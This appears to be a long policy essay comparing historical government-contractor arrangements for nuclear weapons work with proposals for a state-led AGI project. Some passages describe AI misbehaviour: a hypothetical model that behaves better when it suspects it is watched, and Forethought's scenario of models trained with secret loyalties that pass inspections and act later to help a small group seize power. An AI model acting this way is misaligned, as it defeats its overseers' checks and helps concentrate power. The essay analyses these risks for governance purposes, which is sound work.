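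This resembles the GOCO rule that the government decides what work to do and the operator decides how, but investors would provide some of the money. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris doubted that Congress would pay for the whole project. They proposed that investors keep paying for the growth in capabilities and receive profits from any model the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security, control research and oversight. The revenue could be divided according to each company's market value at the time of the merger, though they saw a risk that the companies would gain too much influence over their regulators.

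The operator of a GOCO laboratory gains little from how the government uses the product. The company that ran Hanford for a fee of one dollar, for example, had no financial interest in how its plutonium was used. Investors in this project, by contrast, would earn more if officials judged a model safe to sell, so they would have a strong reason to influence that judgment.

Harris and Harris also suggested that the Energy Department might sponsor a consortium of FFRDCs to oversee the project. Like the Aerospace Corporation, the centres would supervise companies that knew more about the product than they did. Officials would also talk directly to researchers, because people at the companies and in government complained that policy staff filtered what officials heard. Such access would have helped Roy Woodruff, whose director at Livermore blocked his letters about the X-ray laser.

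### Who could stop it

Harris and Harris wanted the project to be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if its leaders found that they could not control the system they were building. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a halt would work. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped immediately by asking a designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt, but would have to reach the designated person, because the data centre would have no outside connection through which to switch it off.

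Congress would give the board, made up mainly of technical experts, the legal power to approve or reject major steps. The project's teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. They would do so before training began, after its first and largest stage, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority.

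These powers go well beyond those of earlier scientific advisers, such as the committee whose advice against the hydrogen bomb Truman rejected.

But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. A board that followed its own rules might therefore stop the project soon after Congress had paid for a race. Politicians would then be under pressure to weaken the board or replace its members. A spy could also sabotage the project by using the staff's power to stop training. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, but this could be too slow in an emergency.

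### Failing companies as national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors lost faith in them. The government would split each company in two. The research side would work like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centres would work like a public water or electricity utility.

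Schneier and Sanders want public managers to make AI useful to society instead of trying to replace people with AGI, so theirs would not be an AGI project. The managers would also limit the resources spent on training according to its costs and benefits to the public. Of all the proposals, this one would give the government the most control over the project's goal and pace.

Schneier and Sanders compare the new bodies to national laboratories but also describe them as government agencies with civil-service pay. At nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories, however, contractors employ the staff outside the federal pay scales. AI researchers would take a large pay cut on civil-service salaries, and Schneier and Sanders accept that those who objected could leave.

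Investors still back the companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies without waiting for them to fail and without paying their owners. He considers this a question of sovereignty and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to do it. The legal obstacles are severe, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Act may allow officials to make companies accept contracts and to control the supply of computing power. These powers could end large training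 runs outside a government project without any change of ownership, though lawyers dispute whether the law goes that far.

### Public shareholdings

Others want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading company give 5 percent of its equity to public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

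A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from names supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed published before the bill, he also called for equal public representation on each company's board.

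With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not impose one unless other shareholders agreed. The government would not receive the models, and company managers would still plan the training. A 5 percent shareholder would share in the profits but have very little control.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warn that officials would be tempted to weaken regulations and suppress competition if a government fund owned shares in AI companies and grew with them. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They propose taxing data centres' energy use and having public institutions build a competing model, as Swiss researchers did with Apertus. Apertus is more transparent than the companies' models but much less capable.

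### Apollo, Warp Speed and Intelsat

The Apollo programme suggests another way to divide the work. Companies built the rockets and spacecraft, but NASA had a large engineering staff to write specifications and check the results. The government also controlled when the programme started and stopped. President Kennedy set the goal and the deadline, and NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970 as its budget shrank. An AGI project like Apollo would first need officials who understood training runs as well as NASA's engineers understood rockets. The Bell Report had called for this kind of technical expertise within government for all the research it funded.

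Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020, depended less on officials' technical judgment. The government backed several vaccines at once, paid for trials and factories, and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The companies chose their scientific approaches and generally kept their patents. Pfizer took no development money and only sold doses to the government. The Food and Drug Administration, a separate regulator, could refuse to authorise a vaccine that the government had already bought. Applied to AI, this model would leave the weights with the companies, and the United States has no regulator with the same power over their release.

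An AGI project modeled on Intelsat would let other countries make some of the decisions. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes in proportion to each member's share. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held most of the shares and managed the system, until the United States gave up its majority in the 1970s. Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies but compared it to the wartime agreement under which Britain had to consent to the use of the atomic bomb. Britain consented in July 1945, after American officials had chosen their course.

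| Decision | Merged contractors (Aschenbrenner) | Energy Department project (Harris and Harris) | Failed companies as laboratories (Schneier and Sanders) | Half the shares (Senator Sanders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Government | Government | Public managers, who would not aim at AGI | Companies, subject to a public veto |
| Technical route | Companies | Companies | Staff of the new public bodies | Companies |
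| Pace and stopping point | Government | Government | Public managers | Companies, subject to a public veto |
| Use | Government first, companies later | Government, with investors sharing in sales | Open to the public | Companies, subject to a public veto |
| Operator | The leading companies together | AI companies, with the choice left open | The government | Each company as now |

### The case against a national project

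Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to all of these plans. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats public shareholdings and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation. He argues that competing companies discover which ideas work, whereas a government that owns AI systems must decide which companies and technical approaches to support. Thierer would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. A Washington Examiner piece, *The government has no business in AI* (2026), discusses a government-built model that would compete with private ones and raises similar doubts about officials' competence.

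Thierer's argument is strong against a single project that forbids rivals but weaker against government direction in general, which can include competition. The Army paid for competing ways to enrich uranium, and the country later had two weapons laboratories, though these rivals all worked for the same customer and towards the same general goal. Markets also do not obviously resolve Aschenbrenner's worry that a company may be unable to act cautiously while its competitors press on.

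A national project could also concentrate too much power in the government. Harris and Harris, who favour preparing for one, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Aschenbrenner argues that constitutions, courts and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. The dispute over Claude makes his argument less reassuring. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans because it owned the model and had other customers. As the operator of a government laboratory, it would have had no right to withhold the model, and its researchers would have had few other places to do the same work.

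An American project might make foreign governments hurry. Harris and Harris say its energy use would be impossible to hide, so China would learn of it and both speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. They answer that China is already racing, and that it would sabotage a private effort too. This is plausible, but a public commitment to race would make a later agreement to slow down harder to propose. (Some critics reject the nuclear precedent altogether, as Gibbons (2026) does in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.)

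Others oppose building superintelligence, whether a company or the government does it. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The government could therefore stop the work without building any systems itself. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which has little chance of passing in the present Congress (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

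### What an operating contract would have to settle

Aschenbrenner called the organisational details "a story for another day", and Harris and Harris did not want to get "bogged down" in the exact configuration. Harris and Harris come closest to specifying contract terms when they divide costs and profits. The history of GOCO laboratories suggests that several other terms would matter at least as much.

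Ownership would probably be the hardest issue to negotiate. A company would arrive with weights, code and training methods that it had paid for, and the project would improve them. If the government owned only the final model, it could use that model but might be unable to build the next one without the same company. At Los Alamos, the government could replace the operators because it owned the whole site and design.

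The contract would also have to specify how the company could use the knowledge its staff gained. Keeping that knowledge strictly separate from the company's commercial models would make the work unattractive to the company, but a loose separation would give it a great advantage over its competitors at public expense.

Aschenbrenner expected staff to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. A company cannot promise that its employees will accept such terms, and researchers might refuse them, as the physicists from MIT refused to become Army officers in 1943.

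Finally, the parties would have to agree on who pays for a catastrophe. An AI company would have good reason to ask for the indemnity that DuPont and AT&T obtained, and a government that granted it would need another way to deter carelessness.

### What the forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an attempt to quantify these possibilities. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. Each made a private estimate, read the others' estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, joined a discussion and then made a final estimate, which did not have to match the others'.

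The organisers asked about an AI system that would let a team of leading researchers improve AI algorithms ten times as fast. They told participants to assume that someone in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also acquired the finished model so that it could decide how to use it. The contractor could still keep a copy. A law that let the president halt a company's training run would not be enough, nor would one that made the company hand over a finished model.

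The participants' median estimates of the probability of a government-led project averaged 34 percent, and their 90 percent intervals ran on average from 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts put the probability at 40 percent and the forecasters at 28 percent. Participants divided the 34 percent among five forms the project could take.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
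| The government coordinates two or more laboratories or companies | 14% |
| One company signs a contract voluntarily | 9% |
| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company | 3% |

Consortia did well partly because the category covered any project that combined two or more organisations, public or private. Participants also thought the government would rather use talent from the whole industry than pick one company. The figures don't show how likely a GOCO project is, because the organisers counted Livermore, which a contractor runs, as a government laboratory. A single new site run the same way would therefore fall in the 4 percent category, while several would count as a consortium.

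The historical data suggested a much higher figure. The organisers classified 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 78 percent of very expensive projects, 63 percent of ambitious scientific ones, 57 percent of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40 percent of technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23 percent of important AI developments. Weighting the groups equally gave an estimate of 59 percent for the new system, with an interval from 21 to 88 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a somewhat different question.

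Both the history and the workshop are uncertain guides. The historical estimate depends heavily on which innovations are counted and which group of them is treated as most relevant. Many of the government's best-known projects date from the Cold War, and private companies can raise much more money today than they could then. The workshop's participants could take these differences into account, but only eleven of the 26 people invited took part. The discussion barely changed their minds, and there is little evidence that forecasts of this kind are accurate over a decade. The experts' higher figure might reflect better knowledge of Washington or more time spent thinking about government projects.

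### What 2026 changes

The workshop's participants gave two main reasons for doubting that the government would lead. Four expected it to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the technology might arrive before officials had organised anything. The second reason became stronger in 2026. Hashim and colleagues reported that by November some people expected AI that could train its own successor as early as the following summer. At Los Alamos, a new operator took over more than three years after officials decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition. Even a new FFRDC takes about 18 months to set up.

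Private investors are also still funding the work, so companies need federal money less. Lawmakers have mostly responded with regulation. Hashim and colleagues describe proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside companies, and a federal bill that covers the risk of self-improving AI.

The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2025. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then tried to cut it off from military contractors. In June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, according to Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser in Lawfare. Trump and a socialist senator were both discussing public ownership. The workshop's participants had considered coercion and nationalisation outside mainstream politics and gave them a combined 7 percent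 chance. Yet none of these actions would count towards the forecast, because the government did not decide to build a model.

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected the government to gain control of AI companies gradually, through many separate measures, without taking them over. A government that can restrict a release, demand early access and influence a company through its contracts may see little reason to accept the cost and blame of ownership.

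A 34 percent probability that a government-led project will build the first system of this kind now looks somewhat high. The government seems more likely to take control of a company's finished model, or of its next one, as three of the workshop's participants suggested. In that case officials would have had no part in choosing the goal or technical route, and the company would already have the model when it negotiated its contract.

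## What the cases predict about control of an AGI project

Government lawyers negotiating with an AI company over a model would have about eighty years of earlier contracts to learn from. The table lists who had the most influence over each decision in practice, which was not always the party with the legal right to decide.

| Case | Goal | Technical route | Pace and stopping point | Use | Operator |
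|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont at Hanford, 1942–46 | Government | DuPont, within the government's limits | Government | President | Groves, though DuPont could refuse |
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | Government, after scientists pressed for a bomb | Director and senior scientists | Government | President | Groves and his colleagues |
| US weapons laboratories, 1946–99 | Presidents and Congress, often on the laboratories' proposals | Laboratories | Presidents, with directors influencing test bans | President | Government, which seldom changed it |
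| RAND, 1946–60s | Air Force, but RAND changed one major goal | RAND | Air Force, though RAND could threaten to close | Officials, including the Air Force's rivals | Air Force |
| Air Force missiles, from 1954 | Air Force, on outside scientists' advice | Contractors' engineers | Air Force | Government | Air Force, under pressure from Congress |
| Los Alamos since 2006 | Government | Laboratory scientists | Government, though the director could stop unsafe work | President | Government, by competition |
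| Britain's AWE since 1993 | Ministers | AWE's scientists | Ministers, though a regulator could halt construction | Ministers | Ministry of Defence |

The evidence is narrower than the table's seven rows suggest. Nearly all these bodies worked on nuclear weapons or ways of delivering them, six of the seven cases are American, and three include Los Alamos. A pattern across the table could therefore come from a single law or one agency's practices.

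### Four patterns and where they fail

The most consistent result is that sponsors chose how to use the product. None of the companies that ran nuclear sites asked for a say over the plutonium or the warheads. People who draw lessons for AI from this history disagree about how much the experts mattered. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* concludes that the people in charge often give little weight to specialists' views on how and when to use a technology. Both are right about different decisions, since scientists had a lot of influence over whether the bomb was built but very little over where the Air Force dropped it.

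RAND is the exception because it produced information, and the Air Force could not keep exclusive control of RAND's studies. A government that received a copy of a model's weights would have much the same problem.

Operators usually chose the technical approach, but from options that officials had already narrowed. The government made DuPont use graphite although DuPont's engineers preferred heavy water, and Groves helped to freeze the implosion design. Operators had the most freedom when officials had no other source of technical advice. Air Force officers relied on Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers to explain the engineers' own choices, whereas the Met Lab's physicists reviewed DuPont's major decisions.

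Letting an AI company choose its technical methods would give it more power than the same arrangement gave DuPont. The design of a reactor determined how much plutonium it produced and how soon, but officials could decide later what to do with the plutonium. The way a company trains a model partly determines what the model will do and which requests it will refuse. Judge Katsas worried that Anthropic might design such limits into Claude. So a government that chose what to build and let the company decide how, as in a GOCO laboratory, would also give up part of the decision about how the model is used.

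The weapons laboratories fit a third pattern, in which operators gain influence over goals as they gain time and expertise. Scientists had almost no say over the bomb's use in 1945, but by 1978 they were helping to shorten a president's proposed test ban. The historian Adam Tooze makes a similar claim about contractors in general in an October 2026 Financial Times column. He cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, which in his account worked hard to keep Washington on alert so that the money would continue. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book of the same name, which argues that experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money by advising the government on arms.

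Contractors' influence did not always grow with time. RAND changed how the Air Force thought about its bombers within about eight years of starting work, then lost influence in the 1960s as the Air Force built up its own staff of analysts. DuPont knew more about making plutonium than any other company and used its position to avoid work it did not want. The University of California held the Los Alamos contract for decades but, as an institution, barely affected weapons policy. Contractors seem to have had influence when they had a stake in the decision and access to several powerful officials, and when few independent experts could contradict their advice.

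CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up. An AGI project might therefore begin with its operator already about as influential as the weapons laboratories became after thirty years.

Replacing an operator changed little below senior management, as the handovers at Los Alamos and AWE showed. The Aerospace Corporation is a partial exception because, although most of its early engineers came from the company it replaced, the change of employer removed a conflict of interest.

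The pattern also depends on government ownership. In an AGI project, a state could expect a handover like the one at Los Alamos only if it owned the computers, code and weights, and the researchers agreed to stay.

### What the companies already hold

In 1942 DuPont brought engineers and managers to a project in which the government supplied nearly everything else. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman 2024) describes the reverse for AI, where the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post on the Genesis Mission says America has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant", which fits the leased supercomputer at Oak Ridge quite well.

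In about 2019, Martin and Halina listed five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project, not all of which still hold. They noted that physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project began, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Researchers still lack a full theory of intelligence, but companies have made rapid progress without one. Martin and Halina also thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend as much as the Manhattan Project cost, which they put at $2 billion, or about $30 billion when they were writing. Private companies now spend far more than that on AI.

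The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, and the July 1945 test showed that it had succeeded, but people do not agree on what would count as AGI. DuPont's duty ended when it handed over plutonium, which the government could weigh and analyse. An AGI contract would need tests to establish whether the company had delivered, and the company would probably know more than the officials about how to pass them. Either party could also use the uncertainty to keep the project going after its original purpose had ended.

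The government would still have something to offer. It controls classified data and can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic in June. It could also buy computing power on a scale that even rich companies might struggle to match. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power by two years. A company that fears falling behind its competitors might accept a lot of government control in return.

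### What a fee can buy

DuPont earned one dollar for building and running a plant that cost about $350 million. The 2006 Los Alamos contract offered its operator up to $79 million a year, or 3.6 percent of a budget of about $2.2 billion. Before that, the University of California could have earned at most about 0.4 percent of a budget of that size.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $79 million in about ten hours, or that amount adjusted for inflation since 2006 in less than a day. The threat of losing a $79 million fee would not influence its managers much.

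Revenue is a generous measure, because Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. A GOCO operator would not make such a loss, because the government reimburses its costs. If the whole company were a GOCO operator, a fee of 3.6 percent on its operating costs of about $17.6 billion for the quarter would come to roughly $630 million, or $2.5 billion a year. If investors valued the company at 20 times that annual income, it would be worth about $50 billion.

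Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On these assumptions, the Los Alamos fee would replace about 3 percent of that value. The multiple of 20 is a guess, but a multiple of 100 would still leave shareholders with less than a sixth of what they had.

The government would also have to reimburse about $70 billion in costs a year, more than twice what all 41 FFRDCs spent in fiscal year 2025. A state project could cost less because it would not need to serve commercial customers, or much more because the companies' spending has been growing quickly.

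A fee alone is very unlikely to persuade a leading AI company to become an operator. The company would probably want to keep its commercial business, which the GOCO rules on separation would make difficult, or receive some other benefit. AT&T's president hoped for help with an antitrust case, and an AI company might want computers, legal protection or limits on its competitors.

Private money also makes an AI project harder to stop. Tooze's *Against historic normalization* (2026) repeats a colleague's observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Hanford's operator would have lost only its one-dollar fee. A government that halted the leading AI companies' work today could expect objections from pension funds, lenders and a large part of the electorate. Companies can also argue that a halt would help China. The AI Now Institute argues that an arms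 race leads people to treat any restraint on the companies as unpatriotic, "like blocking the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project".

### Copies, and people who can refuse

A company that delivers a model's weights can keep an identical copy, which DuPont could not do with plutonium, and a thief can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Owning the weights therefore gives the government the right to use a model but doesn't necessarily keep others from using it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that governments can do very little to stop a model from spreading once a company releases it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training.

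Secrecy might not protect an AGI project for long. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that the wartime project kept Congress and the public uninformed while Soviet spies got deep inside it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security like that at Los Alamos would let key AI ideas leak to rivals at a similar rate.

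Weights also lose value faster than plutonium does. A bomb core made in 1946 could still be used in a bomb in 1950, but a leading AI model can fall behind within months. The government would soon need another model and would have to return to whoever could train one. In the long run, control of the computers, training code and staff probably matters more than possession of the current weights.

In the historical cases, the staff limited what sponsors could do. Groves dropped the plan to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform partly because he needed them and might have lost them. The wartime project employed around 125,000 people at its peak, by Wellerstein's count, and it could not run without them, though most knew nothing of its purpose. Designers who agreed to stay could still slow the work, leave later, or talk to Congress.

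The cases predict that scientists will be able to bargain with the state, as Bacher did in 1943. A government or a company could remove that limit on its control if AI systems did most of the research, which could happen partway through the project. If AI can soon train its own successor, as some people expect, a project might need only a few dozen people, and losing half of them might delay it by only days. Models can also refuse instructions, but their refusals come from training, and whoever controls the training can change them.

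The change need not favour the state over the company. In 1954, officials who could not judge technical work had to hire engineers who could, and those engineers had their own interests. A government with capable AI systems from several suppliers could instead use one company's model to check another's work. This might partly close the gap in expertise, though officials would still need a way to tell when the checking model was wrong.

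### Is the nuclear comparison worth keeping?

Some critics think the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI. Wellerstein objected to such comparisons years before the present AI boom, when people were calling for Manhattan Projects for everything from cancer to cybersecurity. He thought they wanted a large public investment and had forgotten the rest of the history. The project cost five times the $400 million that Vannevar Bush had estimated, and its purpose shifted, with little debate, from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Fewer than a dozen people settled questions of wartime policy.

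Hanford and Oak Ridge took around 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, Wellerstein notes, and Los Alamos only 4 percent, although Los Alamos is the part most people picture. Anyone planning a state AGI project around a few hundred brilliant researchers has probably modelled it on Los Alamos, but the largest costs would be data centres, chips and electricity.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, but she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Unlike a nuclear strike, however, a released model does its damage when some of its many users use it maliciously.

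This complicates the decision about use in the table. One person orders the use of a warhead, but the use of a model depends on several decisions. Somebody decides whether to run it inside the project, whether to sell access to it and whether to let anyone download it, and then customers decide what to do with it. A government could control the first three decisions and still have little control over what customers do.

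Defenders of the nuclear analogy reply that it does not have to fit closely. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many used the comparison in ways that did not depend on similarity. Some borrowed concepts for describing rivalry between states, some drew lessons from failed policies, and some used the ambitious plans of the 1940s to show that governments had once considered ideas that now sound extreme. Hatz argues that even a successful nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI offers a lesson. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) uses the bomb to explain why people keep building something they think might destroy civilisation, and finds the motives eerily similar.

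Hatz's reply is persuasive for the GOCO cases if people use them to raise questions rather than to forecast. Much of the evidence concerns officials who pay for work they cannot fully judge. That problem does not depend on the physics of a bomb, and it also arose at RAND and Aerospace, which ran no reactors. But the critics are right that the starting point was different, because no company had a plutonium business for the government to interrupt.

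Several writers have suggested other models. Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid. Private firms built it piecemeal amid disagreement about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, favour Apollo because it drew on the whole of society. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, proposes the Human Genome Project, which Wellerstein had also mentioned. The grid matches AI's origins best, but it offers little guidance on a single project that ends with one very powerful product, which is when control matters most.

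### One training run under three contracts

Suppose the government wants a model that can do most of the work of an AI researcher. Halfway through training, a test suggests that the model behaves better when it suspects someone is watching, but the engineers cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the test. The researchers want to pause for three months. The Defense Department wants the model for cyber operations as soon as possible, and the company training it wants to sell a weaker version to the public. How this dispute is resolved depends a good deal on the contract.

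In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) AGI project, the state would own the computers and weights, and a company would supply the staff. A government official would decide whether to pause training but would rely on the company's researchers to interpret test results. If they said the risk was serious, the official could overrule them, as Truman overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb. The company's director could temporarily stop training on safety grounds, as the Los Alamos director stopped plutonium work in 2013. When training ended, the Defense Department would get the model, and the company would have no right to sell it.

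The evidence is strongest for having a company's researchers build AGI on government-owned computers, since this arrangement resembles Hanford and Los Alamos. But the researchers could apply the training methods they learned on the project to their employer's own products. The company might then reach the same capability a few months later on computers the government did not own, and officials would control only one of the two models.

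**The company owns everything, and the state holds a veto.** Here the company decides whether to pause. The government can forbid the next step only if it learns about the test, either from the company's reports or from inspectors inside the company. The veto works best against public release, because a release is visible. It does not give the Defense Department the model, and the company could refuse to supply it for cyber operations, as Anthropic refused two other uses. The company could also keep using the model to help train its successor, unless the veto covered internal use.

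None of the GOCO cases had a veto that worked this way. The closest examples are the independent regulator that could halt construction at AWE, the drug regulator during Operation Warp Speed, and the restriction on Fable 5. These suggest that a state can stop a visible product, but they give little reason to think it could stop a single decision made inside a company. If progress became very fast, the veto might not survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if capability jumped suddenly enough, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next and would itself choose whether to give the weights to political leaders.

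The government could set up a new non-profit that hires from the companies, as the Air Force did with the Aerospace Corporation. The non-profit's board would decide on any pause, but its sponsor could cut its budget. Its researchers would no longer work for a company with a product to sell, so their advice might be more reliable than a company's. The Defense Department would get the model if the contract gave the government title to it.

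The main difficulty would be starting the non-profit. Aerospace supervised other firms' missiles and didn't have to build its own. An AI non-profit would need weights and code to start from, which the companies own, and enough computers for training, most of which the companies also own. It would also have to match the companies' salaries. Once it was running, its managers could threaten to close it, as RAND's did, and if its existence depended on training models, they might be reluctant to stop training them.

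The table shows who would probably make each decision, with a judgment of how well the evidence supports that prediction. "Strong" means most of the cases support the prediction and no difference between AI and the bomb obviously overturns it.

| Decision | State owns, company staffs | Company owns, state vetoes | New non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Government, on the company's advice (moderate) | Company (strong) | Government at first, then increasingly the non-profit (moderate) |
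| Technical route | Company's staff (strong) | Company (strong) | Non-profit's staff (strong) |
| Pace and stopping point | Government, while it understands the advice (moderate) | Company, unless officials learn of a problem in time (weak) | Government through the budget, though the non-profit could refuse (weak) |
| Use | Government (strong, but weaker if the company keeps a copy) | Company, within the veto (moderate) | Government, if it owns the weights (moderate) |
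| Operator | Government, but slowly (moderate) | The company stays, and the state can only buy elsewhere (strong) | Government, with few alternatives (moderate) |

The cases offer the weakest evidence about control over the decision to stop, which a safety problem would make the most urgent. Sponsors had formal power over the pace in every case, but they rarely had to use it against an operator who knew of a danger that they did not. At the B Reactor and in the drum from Los Alamos, neither side had identified the danger before it appeared.

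### Do two parties check each other?

Dividing an AGI project between a government and a company could keep either from having too much power. Alternatively, each could blame the other while a few leaders of both agreed on what to do. The historical cases include examples of both outcomes.

Operators sometimes restrained the state. The physicists kept Los Alamos civilian, and in 1995 Hecker refused to tell the Pentagon that nuclear tests were essential. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business rather than drop its last two limits. In each case, those who refused had some standing that did not depend on the sponsor, such as other work, a scientific reputation or other customers.

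There are at least as many cases of concealment and shared blame. Outsiders could not establish who had authorised the Green Run, and Woodruff's objections to the X-ray laser got no further than his own director. At Burghfield, the contractor and the ministry both failed to supervise the work, and the public paid the resulting costs.

Control of a laboratory would matter more if it built advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, so they would no longer need other people's cooperation. The head of an AI project could train models with secret loyalties, which pass every inspection and act later. A few insiders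 could also have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, cyberattack or weapons design.

A contract can help uncover a model's hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive, because the government has a strong motive to search for it and can make the company pay for the search. But once officials own the weights, they can retrain the model without the company, which may never learn of it. Under a GOCO contract that gives the state the weights, the company's ability to check the state could therefore end on the day of delivery. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the government needed the laboratory to change a weapon's design.

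Exclusive access is an even harder problem because both parties could benefit from it and would have little reason to complain. The company would gain a protected position, and the president would gain capabilities that no rival had. The army and the company that built Hanford also shared a goal, which is partly why their contract worked so smoothly.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse that bind everyone in the project, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. The two American weapons design laboratories would not have met that standard, because the University of California ran both.

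Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies the same concern to a merger of the AI companies. With one project instead of several, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also become more entangled with the government, because there is only one president to deal with. To compensate, its designers could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that these measures would hold, since nothing concrete would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. A single official could also remove them more easily than end competition between separate AI companies.

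Forethought thinks a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, and that several companies might end up concentrating power anyway. It calls the overall effect very unclear and guesses that a merger would do more harm than good. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates the risk of permanent authoritarian rule as high under an American national project and medium under light regulation, but expects the national project to be much better at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Neither judgment rests on much direct evidence, and Barnett and Scher list the lessons of earlier public-private partnerships among their open research questions.

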